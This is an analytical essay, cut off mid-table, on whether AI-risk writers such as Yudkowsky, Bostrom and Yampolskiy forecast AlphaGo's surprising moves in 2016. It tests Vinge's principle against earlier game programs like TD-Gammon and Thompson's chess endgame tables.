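Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, defined an agent as cognitively uncontainable if we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. For a human novice, a top chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not reach out and tip over the board. Tic-tac-toe is an exception, as it was for Wiener, because even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

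The observer in this example is a novice, as Yudkowsky was compared with Kasparov. Applying the example to the Seoul games assumes that AlphaGo was roughly as far above Redmond as a chess program is above a beginner. Some people concluded this after watching the games, but the page gives no way to tell in advance.

Yudkowsky also noted on this page that a program could be less competent than people and still unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. He thought most anecdotes about surprising algorithms could be viewed this way. This explanation fits Bostrom's oscillator well, and perhaps AlphaGo's bad moves in game 4. On Yudkowsky's view, then, a move can astonish the commentators without being evidence that the player is smarter than they are.

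In the strong form of uncontainability, an agent uses facts we do not know to build strategies that we would not recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century might have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics behind it. This is the clearest statement before the match of what it means for a solution to be unrecognised. It is unclear whether a Go move can qualify, because Lee knew the rules and could see every stone. The only facts he could have lacked were about how the game would go after each move. Almost any deep move in chess or Go is strongly uncontainable for a weak player if such facts count, but no Go move is if they do not.

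Other Arbital pages are harder to date. The copy of *Vingean uncertainty* on the GreaterWrong site has no date or revision history, so it can't show which sentences were there before March 2016. The page defines Vingean uncertainty as being less sure of a more capable agent's exact actions and more sure of their outcome. Its example uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, in place of Kasparov, and contrasts it with an imaginary program that moves at random.

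Many of the ideas in *Cognitive uncontainability* must be older than the match, whatever the page's own date. Yudkowsky had already used the example of a random opponent in 2008, along with the idea that a strong player's surprising move is bad news for the other side. *Cognitive uncontainability* also argues that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves would play as well as Deep Blue. Its exception for very simple, closed domains repeats the point about tic-tac-toe.

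The dated texts do not contain *instrumental efficiency*, which means having no errors that the observer could identify in advance. On Arbital this idea explains why we should assume Deep Blue's unexpected move is better than the one we thought best. Yudkowsky's commentary on the AlphaGo match, which the Future of Life Institute published, uses "instrumental efficiency" and "unforeseen maximum" as labels for things AlphaGo did. An unforeseen maximum occurs when the option that scores highest on a goal is not where people expected it to be. He probably had both ideas before the first game, since he used the labels as ready-made terms, but that doesn't show when any particular sentence on Arbital was written.

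It is also not established how the Arbital pages on unforeseen maximum, efficiency and *edge instantiation* (the idea that the highest-scoring solution often lies at some extreme) were worded before March 2016. A 2015 creation date would not settle this, because the relevant text is the last revision before the match.

The missing date matters most for the efficiency page, because efficiency rules out more than the other ideas do. If AlphaGo was efficient relative to professionals, they should not have been able to identify its errors as it made them, except by luck. Commentators could have tested this move by move, and AlphaGo's reply to Lee's wedge in game 4 would have been a good test. A copy of the page from February 2016 would be better evidence of an advance prediction than all the remarks about unforeseen tactics.

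### Whether anyone had applied the claim to Go

None of the texts with secure dates applies the claim to Go. Wiener wrote about checkers and chess, and Yudkowsky about chess and tic-tac-toe. Bostrom wrote about Go, but only about how soon a program would beat the champion. Someone may have made a definite forecast about AlphaGo's style in a forum or a Go magazine during the six weeks between DeepMind's announcement of the win over Fan Hui and the first game in Seoul.

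None of these texts gives a rate for surprising moves. The table lists what each author expected people to see. Only *Belief in Intelligence* names a result that would have counted against it, so for the other texts the last column gives the result that would most clearly have done so.

| Text | Date | System | Observable | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | 6 May 1960 | Learning programs in games without a complete theory | Unpredicted tactics; understanding that may come late | Programmers regularly foreseeing the tactics of programs that beat them |
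| Samuel's reply to Wiener | 16 September 1960 | Any programmed machine | Nothing about particular moves | No result of a game |
| "Expected Creative Surprises" | 24 October 2008 | Any player much stronger than the observer | Unpredicted moves that tend to precede a win | Surprising moves by the stronger player that usually made its position worse |
| *Belief in Intelligence* | 25 October 2008 | A player believed to be stronger, with a known goal | The final result | Draws or losses |
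| Bostrom on unintended solutions | 2014 | Mainly superintelligence | A goal met in a way its makers did not intend | No result of a Go match |
| Bostrom on Go | 2014 | Go programs improving by about one dan a year | A win over the champion in about a decade | A win much earlier or later, if the trend held |
| Yudkowsky on uncontainability | 1 July 2015, updated 16 December 2015 | An agent in a domain too rich for the observer | Unconsidered strategies; unrecognised ones in the strong form | Novices listing a top program's strategies in advance |
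| Arbital on Vingean uncertainty | Copy without a date | An agent more capable than the observer | Uncertain moves with a more certain outcome | Weaker players predicting its exact moves |
| Arbital on efficiency | Wording before March 2016 not established | An agent efficient relative to the observer | No errors that the observer can identify in advance | Professionals reliably picking out its errors as it made them |

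## What does the argument from superior skill predict about moves in a game?

Vinge's principle might still imply how often surprising moves should occur, even though none of the dated texts gives a rate. If the principle meant that a program stronger than Lee had to play moves like move 37, then winning the five-game match with only conventional moves would have refuted it, even if no one had said so beforehand.

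### The steps of the argument

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. For a game of that kind, the argument runs as follows:

1. The machine plays better than you do.
2. If you could predict its move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it does.
3. So there are positions in which you cannot predict its move.
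4. You know that the machine is trying to win, and you believe it is good enough to succeed.
5. So you can be more confident about the result than about the moves.

The restriction excludes tic-tac-toe, where step 1 is impossible against anyone who knows the basic strategy. Even there, you may not be able to guess a perfect player's first move, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw with correct play. An opponent can be unpredictable just because it has several equally good moves.

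Go is complicated enough for the argument, though it is not an extreme case. The wiki page *rich domain* lists domains from tic-tac-toe through chess and Go to the Internet and the real world, where the games include only what happens on the board. Tic-tac-toe played in the real world comes after Go, because a player can also act off the board. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine gets online and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

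Step 2 needs Arbital's qualification "without machine aid". A reader of the page objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. That is true in principle, but the person and the paper together would then play as well as Deep Blue, so step 2 still holds for the combination. The objection does show that the limit is practical, because people cannot do the calculations in their heads during a game.

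Step 5 depends on a gap in skill. AlphaGo's policy network correctly predicted human experts' moves 57% of the time, while nobody can do much better than 50% at predicting the winner before a game between equal players. Between equal players, then, the next move is easier to predict than the result. As one player gets stronger, the result becomes more certain and, according to Vinge's principle, that player's moves become harder for the other to predict.

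### How many moves have to be unpredictable?

Step 3 is only the claim that you will miss some moves. It would be true if you missed half of the machine's moves, or if you missed one in a thousand and the machine won because of that move.

Chess gives some idea of how prediction and strength are related. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to predict the judgements of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, on positions from 10 million human games. The networks estimate how Stockfish would rate each legal move and play the one with the highest estimate, without searching ahead. A small network chose Stockfish's top move 63% of the time. The largest network played fast games against humans at grandmaster level, with a rating of 2895 on the website Lichess. In a tournament between programs, however,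 its rating was about 400 points below that of the version of Stockfish it had learned from. By the usual rating formula, a player with that disadvantage is expected to score about 9% of the available points.

The rate of agreement is also a poor guide to strength, because two predictors can miss nearly the same number of moves while one misses far more of the important ones. Ruoss and colleagues trained another small network to copy Stockfish's chosen moves directly, without estimating the value of the alternatives. It agreed with Stockfish 57% of the time, close to the 63% above. But it solved only 66% of the test puzzles, against 83% for the network that estimated values, and finished 492 rating points behind it when the two methods competed.

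Vinge's principle doesn't predict what share of AlphaGo's moves professionals would guess. They might have guessed 40% or 80%, and AlphaGo could have been the stronger player either way.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy presented the argument in 2019 as a formal impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of an intelligent system, even if we know its final goals. In his proof, a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make those decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

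Yampolskiy's conclusion follows almost by definition if "predict" means predicting every decision and being smart means being able to produce the right decisions. The result is compatible with almost perfect prediction, because a person who got one decision in a million wrong would not have predicted the system "consistently". Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance and says the result points to a general limit on how well it can work, but the proof does not establish where that limit is.

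Making the same decisions as another player does not always mean being equally smart. A spectator who can read a chess program's next move off its screen predicts it perfectly but may be bad at chess. Arbital's phrase about machine aid excludes this spectator, but Yampolskiy's proof has no such condition. The proof also has no exception for simple games. At tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence can do no better than draw against a competent child, and the child could match its play without being as smart in general.

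Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to bad chess programs as well as good ones, so it gives no reason to expect more surprises from a stronger player. It also does not rule out finding a particular program's next move by running a copy.

His practical examples include Deep Blue and AlphaZero, whose developers did not know what the program would decide "for every turn". That is correct, but developers of weak programs usually don't know either. The examples would support the argument only if developers predicted weak programs better than strong ones, and he does not compare them. He quoted the proof unchanged the following year in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The proof is a reasonable argument that people cannot foresee everything a smarter system does, but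 it does not show that the system's actions will look strange.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to explain what you should conclude after a surprising move. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random with those probabilities. On every turn you have the same expectations about both players' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

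An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the machine has three possible moves. You think it will play A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05, and that these moves would give it winning chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. To keep the comparison simple, only this one move can differ between the two cases, and Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in both.

Your estimates for B and C are averages, because either move may be better than it looks. The table gives one set of possibilities that fits all the numbers.

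| What is true of the position | Your probability | Win chance after A | After B | After C | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C are as weak as they look | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 | A |
| B has a strength you missed | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.38 | B |
| C has a strength you missed | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 | C |
| Average over all three | | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | |

RandomBlue picks without looking at the position. Before it moves, you put the machine's chance of winning at

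$$0.70\times0.60+0.25\times0.55+0.05\times0.40=0.5775$$

If RandomBlue then plays C, you have learned nothing about whether C has a hidden strength, so your estimate of its chance drops from about 0.58 to your average for C, which is 0.40. RandomBlue is also a worse player than you, since you would always choose A and have a chance of 0.60.

A sound engine, meaning one that always finds the best move, plays C only if the last of the three possibilities is true. Before it moves, you put its chance of winning at

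$$0.70\times0.60+0.25\times0.70+0.05\times0.78=0.634$$

If it plays C, your estimate rises to 0.78. If it plays A, your estimate falls slightly to 0.60, because you now know neither of the other moves was better. The same move, with the same forecast probability of 5%, raises your estimate for one machine and lowers it for the other.

Your beliefs about the moves in a chess game do not contain your beliefs about the result. This may seem odd, since the moves and the rules together determine the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses this puzzle using the chess program Stockfish 17. You know the rules but cannot work out all their consequences, so a surprising move by a better player tells you something new about those consequences.

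Even with a perfect engine, a surprising move does not always raise your estimate. Suppose C is worth exactly 0.40, but you missed a reply that reduces both A and B to 0.30. The engine plays C because it is the least bad move, and your estimate should fall from about 0.60 to 0.40. Arbital allows for this but says you should mostly expect C to be better than you thought. That is reasonable if you studied the likely moves carefully and dismissed C quickly, because you are then most likely to be wrong about C.

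### When the engine makes mistakes

All of this assumed that the engine never errs. Now suppose it blunders on 2% of its moves. When it blunders, it plays a move like C 30% of the time. When it chooses soundly, it plays such a move only 1% of the time, because moves that look that bad are seldom best. If it then plays C, the probability that this is a blunder is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.30}{0.02\times0.30+0.98\times0.01}=\frac{0.0060}{0.0158}\approx0.38$$

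The engine is right 98% of the time, so in 10,000 moves it would make 200 blunders, 60 of which look like C. Among its 9,800 sound moves, 98 look like C. So 158 moves would astonish you, and 60 of them, more than a third, would be mistakes.

If C's chance of winning is 0.78 when the move is sound and 0.38 when it is a blunder, as in the table, your estimate of that chance after seeing the move is about 0.63. That is close to your estimate before the move, so the surprise gives you almost no information about who is winning.

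The answer depends heavily on the error rate. If the engine blunders on only 0.1% of its moves, C is a mistake about 3% of the time. If it blunders on more than about 3.2%, C is more likely than not to be a mistake, and at 10% the probability is 77%. The answer also depends on how rarely sound moves look like C. With the original 2% blunder rate, if only one sound move in a thousand looks like C, the probability of a blunder rises from 38% to 86%. The stranger the move, the closer to faultless an engine has to be before the move is evidence of strength. Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that a superior player's surprising moves made him more confident of losing therefore holds for an amateur facing Kasparov, but not for every pair of unequal players.

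The argument depends on instrumental efficiency, which being the better player does not guarantee. A program can win most of its games and still make mistakes that a weaker player would spot, as AlphaGo did in game 4.

Strong programs also make some strange moves for simple reasons rather than as part of a deep plan. Ruoss and colleagues found that their networks were sometimes slow to finish games they were winning. The networks sorted win chances into a limited number of bands, and several winning moves could fall into the top one. In one game, a network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a winning line that took five, because it rated both moves equally.

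Kasparov seems to have met a worse case in 1997, in the first game of his second match against Deep Blue. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one designer's account that a glitch stopped the computer from selecting one of the moves it had analysed, so it played a random move, which Kasparov mistook for deeper strategy. He won the game anyway. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston repeats the writer Nate Silver's view that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, and notes that he never beat the machine again. Nobody can know how much the move affected him. If the designer's account is right, Kasparov credited Deep Blue's skill for a move that really came from something like RandomBlue.

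### A random opponent is surprising too

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post objected that an opponent who moves at random also combines unpredictable moves with a predictable outcome, and that each ridiculous move makes you surer of that outcome. That is true, but you grow surer that you will win, rather than lose as you would against a stronger player. You can draw the right conclusion from a surprising move only if you already have some idea which kind of opponent you are facing.

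A surprising move may not help you tell whether your opponent is Deep Blue or RandomBlue, which plays at random. If you give C a probability of 5% for both, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.05, or 1, and seeing C doesn't change the odds. Surprise would even be evidence against Deep Blue if RandomBlue chose evenly among 40 legal moves. Each move would then have a probability of 2.5%, so RandomBlue would be 25 times as likely as Deep Blue to play a move that you gave Deep Blue a probability of only 0.1%.

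This also undermines Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. If your forecasts are accurate on average, Deep Blue and RandomBlue will surprise you equally often, although RandomBlue knows no more about chess than you do. To tell them apart, you need to see how the game develops after the surprising moves, or who wins.

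### Which kinds of surprise follow

Superior skill leads to *unpredicted* moves almost by definition. If AlphaGo was better than Redmond, and he had no machine to help him, there had to be positions where he would have picked a different move, just as there would be with a stronger human player.

The argument from superior skill does not predict that a program will play moves professionals have not considered. Suppose a program plays 100 moves in a game. Each time, a professional writes down three candidate moves, and the program always plays the best of the three. The professional's favourite is the best one only two times out of three, so the program plays about 33 moves the professional did not predict. That could easily be enough to win, even though the professional had considered every move. Predicting unconsidered moves requires the further premise that the best moves are sometimes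 missing from people's lists and that the program's search will find them.

That premise is plausible, and some evidence from chess supports it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that seemed to be missing from human games, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 0–38% of these positions. After studying its calculations, they found its move in 42–58% of new positions based on the same ideas. The study had no comparison group and the positions varied in difficulty, so part of the improvement may have had other causes. Because the researchers selected the positions, we also can't infer from the low initial scores how often AlphaZero would surprise a grandmaster in an ordinary game.

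The grandmasters' comments distinguish the kinds of surprise better than their scores do, because counting only wrong guesses groups them all together. One grandmaster had found AlphaZero's first move but wrote of a later queen move in its calculations that "it didn't occur to me". In another position, the same idea called for a pawn advance, which a grandmaster considered but misjudged, rejecting it because of a rook move in reply. AlphaZero calculated beyond that reply and evaluated the rook as misplaced. Schut and colleagues report that in the final test the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else.

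Predicting *unrecognised* moves requires a premise about knowledge, as in Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner. The wiki page *strong uncontainability* bases the case for such strategies on history and on the parts of the world we do not understand, such as human psychology. Against that case, it cites domains we understand well. For example, we can be fairly sure that an agent, however clever, will not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

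Go is an unusually well-known domain because an observer can lack only facts about how the game would continue. Whether a good move goes unrecognised therefore depends on how long it takes to check. A forced checkmate in chess can be very hard to find but quick to verify once someone shows you the moves. A Go move that prepares for a fight 50 moves later may be too hard to check before the game ends.

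The grandmasters often saw the point of AlphaZero's moves and called some of them clever, but they could also see its calculations. The study therefore doesn't show what they would have thought if an opponent had just played the moves. We also can't infer from superior skill alone whether professionals would understand a program's moves, because it could beat Lee using only moves whose purpose any professional would see within a minute.

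## Had game programs already surprised experts before AlphaGo?

Superior skill doesn't determine what a program's moves will look like, but anyone writing in 2008 or 2015 could also look at earlier programs. They had been playing checkers, chess, backgammon and Go for decades, and strong human players had recorded what they thought of the moves.

### Samuel's checkers program

In work published in 1959, Samuel tried two kinds of learning in a checkers program. In the first, the program stored about 53,000 positions with their scores, which made it a "better-than-average novice". In the second, it scored positions on 16 features drawn from a list of 38. While playing against another version of itself, it adjusted the features' weights and swapped some features for others on the list. This second method could let a program learn to play better than its author. Samuel refused to give the program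 standard openings, and some of the features on his list had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore.

Samuel was not a checkers master, so his program's beating him is little evidence about experts. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook later became unbeatable at checkers, reviewed the game in a passage reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He found that Nealey's tournament results had never justified IBM's description, and that Nealey lost because of an elementary mistake.

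Samuel's notes on the game call one of the program's later moves "le coup de maître", the master stroke. Chinook's analysis showed that the move was a blunder that would have let Nealey draw. Nealey also missed this, and wrote that the machine had played the ending perfectly. He won a rematch by post, with one win and five draws. Afterwards he said that the program might find an "extraordinary move" that a man with a gifted imagination never would. This sounds much like what people said about AlphaGo in 2016. In 1966, Samuel's program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

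By the mid-1960s, a respectable player had already credited a program with moves beyond human imagination, although the program did not play well. Praise like Nealey's is weak evidence unless someone can check the moves.

### Chess endings that masters could not explain

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, removed that doubt for a small part of chess. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) describes his method. For an ending with only a few pieces, the computer lists every legal position and marks those that are checkmate. It then works backwards, marking the positions where one side can mate in one move, then those where every move by the other side leads to one of those positions, and so on. When the computer can mark no more positions, the resulting table gives the result of every position with perfect play, and the fastest win where there is one.

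Thompson's table for queen against rook covered 1.9 million positions, and its longest win took 31 moves. Strong players told him the ending was easy to win, then failed to beat the computer's defence. Walter Browne, three times champion of the United States, could not win within 50 moves. But the 14-year-old Peter Leko, after failing one evening, worked out a method in bed that night and won flawlessly in the morning. The masters' trouble with this ending was at least partly due to lack of practice.

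The ending of two bishops against a knight was a more serious case. In 1851, Kling and Horwitz published a defensive position in which they thought the side with the knight could not lose, and every later authority agreed. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), published in the chess endings magazine EG, reports that Thompson's table proved them wrong. The two bishops win from that position and from the ending as a whole, apart from some exceptional short draws, though winning can take 66 moves. EG divided the winning line into five phases. The fourth, which lasts about 23 moves, had appeared in no book, and the magazine described it as having at times an "excruciating slowness and mystery".

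Experts could not say what some of these moves were for, even when they could see the whole line and knew from the table that it won. They did have some warning of the result. EG's editor had shown in 1972 that the defender could be forced out of the 1851 position, but had left open whether the defender could set it up again in another corner. The editor recommended this ending to Thompson for that reason.

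None of this was obscure by the time of AlphaGo. A computer-science blog post, *can we solve chess one day* (2010), mentions in passing that Thompson's tables had overturned centuries of belief about which endings were drawn. Players could also learn from the results. According to *A Database as a Second*, the tables had hardly affected grandmaster play by 1992, but that year Jan Timman used published computer analysis of this ending to prepare for an adjourned game against Jonathan Speelman, which he won.

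In the early 1980s Thompson also told Friedel a parable about how perfect play would look over a whole game. God, who has calculated all of chess, plays the world champion. God's position soon looks ruined and he loses material, but he isn't worried, because the game is still a draw. When the champion finally makes a mistake, God wins with moves the champion can't understand at all.

Friedel's story comes closer than anything in Wiener or Bostrom to predicting that the best moves will look bad to the best human. He retold it after AlphaGo, so hindsight may have shaped the wording, but he says he published a version in a German chess magazine a couple of years after the conversation. The story also describes a perfect player, which AlphaGo was not.

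### TD-Gammon

Endgame tables are built by checking every possibility, which no one can do for a full game of chess or Go. The best precedent for AlphaGo is a backgammon program that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track in opposite directions. A player who lands on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start, but two or more checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal plays for each, so looking far ahead is impractical and good play depends on judgement.

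Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains how the program acquired that judgement. A neural network takes in a position and estimates how the game will end. On each turn the program scores the position after every legal play and picks the play with the best score. The network starts with random weights, so early games wander on for hundreds or thousands of turns, when human games take about 50 or 60. After each turn the weights change according to

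$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at turn $t$, $w$ is the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how much each weight affected the estimate at turn $k$. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in one turn, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the formula shifts the weights to raise it. $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, for example, the position two turns earlier counts 0.49 times as much as the latest one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so all the learning ultimately depends on who won.

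A version of TD-Gammon given only the positions of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, matching Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encode concepts that human experts use, TD-Gammon became much stronger than any previous program. It did not imitate human plays, but its best versions evaluated positions partly using human concepts.

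It played three series against some of the best players in the world, and narrowly lost each of them.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (late 1991) | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Goulding, Woolsey, Snellings, Sylvester, Russell and others | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

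Short backgammon matches are an unreliable measure of skill because luck with the dice affects the result. A program beat the reigning world champion in a short match in 1979, but Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged it clearly weaker than the best human players. He thought the later TD-Gammon 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of their level. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's most respected analysts, studied dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that its positional judgement was far better than his own, though he could still outplay it in some technical positions.

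TD-Gammon changed how backgammon experts played the opening. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played a first roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, which is called *slotting*. This leaves the checker exposed, but if the opponent doesn't hit it, the player can quickly build a strong position. The alternative is *splitting*, which uses the 1 to separate the two checkers that start furthest back. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon in which splitting came out better. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

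Experts already knew about splitting but had settled on another play, so they had not predicted the program's choice, just as Go experts had not predicted Master's early 3-3 invasion. Those three rolls make up only a fifth of opening rolls, since the first roll of the game is never a double.

Tesauro's other example is more like move 37. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a 4-4, which gave him four moves of four spaces each. He used two to hit an enemy checker and hold that point, and the other two to build a block. Three world-class commentators approved, and Tesauro wrote that it was hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else. TD-Gammon chose the same first two moves but used the other two to advance the two rear checkers to a point that players had considered inferior. Its analysis rated this play nearly a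 tenth of a point better than Sylvester's.

The evidence that experts did not expect this play is better than the evidence for move 37, because Sylvester and the commentators had committed themselves years before anyone consulted the program. But Tesauro picked the example because it was striking, and the analysis came from TD-Gammon itself. Tesauro used *rollouts*, in which the program plays out each option thousands of times with different dice and counts the results. The program's role would be a serious problem if the analysis had relied on the network's estimates, which were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more. By then most experts trusted these rollouts, and for the opening rolls they also had tournament results.

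The matches also complicate the argument from superior skill, because TD-Gammon surprised and corrected the world's best players without being better than they were overall. Its judgement came from a different source, so it made different mistakes. Tesauro thought learning without human teachers was "liberating" because the program did not inherit human prejudices. This explanation fits AlphaGo Zero better than the AlphaGo of 2016, which had started by learning to predict human moves.

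Tesauro was also cautious about Go. He thought the dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions. In a game without dice, a program that plays only itself may explore a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. So in 1995 there was good reason to expect a self-taught Go program to play strangely, but less reason to expect its strange moves to be good.

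### Deep Blue's human-looking move

Deep Blue's second match against Kasparov, in 1997, points the other way. By the usual account, the computer passed up a chance to win pawns in game 2 and played a quiet move that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov found this so unlike a machine that he suspected a person had intervened, which IBM denied. (The apparently random move that one of the designers blamed on a glitch came in game 1.)

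Kasparov had reasons for thinking of computers as greedy. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and winning every game. He got into trouble on one board, but escaped because the machine accepted a sacrifice it should have refused. In 1997, a computer surprised him by making the kind of move a strong human might have made.

This episode suggests that superhuman play need not look alien. Sometimes the best move is one that human masters already like, and a stronger program will play it more reliably. The move was surprising only because people didn't expect it from a computer.

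By 2010, Kasparov thought that chess programs had made human players less dogmatic. He described the programs as "entirely free of prejudice and doctrine" and said that players who trained with them had begun to judge a move only by whether it worked. So six years before AlphaGo's match, readers could have learned that computers were overturning conventional wisdom in chess.

### Go programs that gave points away

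*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that early Go programs judged positions by estimating territory, as people do. Researchers then tried *playouts*, in which the program finishes the game with random moves many times and counts how often it wins. In 2003, Bouzy and Helmstetter found that this gave fairly reasonable play with no knowledge of good positions. In 2006, programmers combined playouts with a search through possible moves to create Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo later used. Crazy Stone and MoGo were among the first programs to use it. Gelly and Silver report in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that MoGo was the first program to reach master level on a small 9-by-9 board.

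A programmer can use playouts to maximise the probability of winning or the expected score. Chen (2004) argued for maximising the probability of winning, as AlphaGo later did. Suppose one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 1, while another wins by 60 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. Their average scores are 0.8 and 8 points, so a program that maximises the expected score picks the second move and loses 80% of the time.

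Go players got used to programs that follow Chen's rule giving up points when ahead. In the forum discussion *Playing computers finally good for your game?*, CarlJung told other players that Monte Carlo programs minimise risk when ahead and do not try to win by more. Another player mentioned the silly moves such programs make when behind. By July 2016, a forum member in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016) treated the "tendency of MCTS to give up points when ahead" as common knowledge and counted AlphaGo's slack endgames as another case.

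Older programs had behaved the same way whenever several moves led to the same result. Samuel noticed that a checkers program with two kings against one might never finish the game, because every move kept the win. He fixed this by slightly lowering the score of wins that were further away. Thompson's chess computer would give up its queen for a rook in a drawn position because the game would still be a draw.

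Someone who knew how AlphaGo chose its moves could therefore have predicted before game 1 that it would win by small margins and give up points when it was safely ahead. The prediction would have been wrong if AlphaGo had fought for every point in games it had already won. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) later described both habits as consequences of the way AlphaGo and its successors were built. But the prediction follows from the goal the program was given, not from its superhuman skill. Weak Monte Carlo programs also gave points away, so this habit is not evidence that stronger players are harder to predict.

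The professionals' remarks before the match were less specific about style. Lee forecast the score. Redmond hoped to see something "brand new", but he connected this with programs eventually becoming less influenced by humans. Tesauro had explained TD-Gammon in the same way. By that reasoning, the real novelty should have come with AlphaGo Zero, more than a year later.

### How bold was the forecast?

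By 2015, anyone who expected a strong program to overturn some expert opinion was extending a known pattern. Programs had already done so in chess endings and backgammon, and chess players had grown used to it in the rest of their game.

Even so, the pattern might not have held for Go. Experts' views of backgammon had been changing for 20 years before Tesauro wrote, so there may have been more left to correct in backgammon than in Go, which professionals had studied for centuries. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the programs that surprised someone. People don't cite the games that 32 chess computers lost to Kasparov in 1985 as examples of machine originality.

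People who knew that earlier game programs had surprised experts had less to learn from AlphaGo's match. Take the claim that a program stronger than the best Go players will make good moves they did not expect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AlphaGo's play in Seoul was nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who knew nothing about earlier programs might have given the claim a probability of 50%, and the match would raise that to 90%. Someone who knew about TD-Gammon and the endgame tables might have started at 90% and would end at about 99%, more confident than the first person but with less of that confidence coming from AlphaGo.

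The match does even less to support the theory behind the claim. Yudkowsky expected surprising moves because he thought a more capable agent is hard to predict. A backgammon player could have expected them just because a program had surprised experts before. Both would have given AlphaGo's strange moves a high probability, so the likelihood ratio between their explanations is close to 1, and the moves are little evidence for one over the other. To test which explanation is better, we would need a case where their predictions differ, such as a program that is much stronger than earlier ones but learned entirely from human examples.

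A reader of Tesauro could have made a more definite forecast than Wiener or Yudkowsky did. If Go was like backgammon, a program as strong as the best human players would agree with them about most moves but reject a few rules they had followed for decades, and most of those players would adopt its choices within a few years. This forecast would have been wrong if AlphaGo had played like a professional throughout, or so strangely that nobody could learn anything from it.

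## What was claimed about AlphaGo's moves in March 2016, and how has it held up?

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued from his own ideas about optimizers rather than from backgammon. He wrote the main text after game 2 and posted it as AlphaGo was winning game 3, so later games could still prove him wrong. After game 4 he added a note calling the post "at least partially invalidated by the way AlphaGo lost Game 4". The Future of Life Institute republished it with the note on 15 March, the day of game 5.

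Professionals who analysed the first two games thought that Lee had been doing well and that the advantage later shifted to AlphaGo. Yudkowsky suspected there had been no shift. He argued that because AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, the board could look balanced to a human while Lee's chances steadily shrank through small errors that nobody noticed. If so, he wrote, the match illustrated eleven ideas. The table shows which of them have a securely dated statement from before the match.

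| Idea | What he thought the match illustrated | Dated statement before the match |
|---|---|---|
| Edge instantiation | AlphaGo's best strategy lacked a typical feature of human play, a visible lead | Not established |
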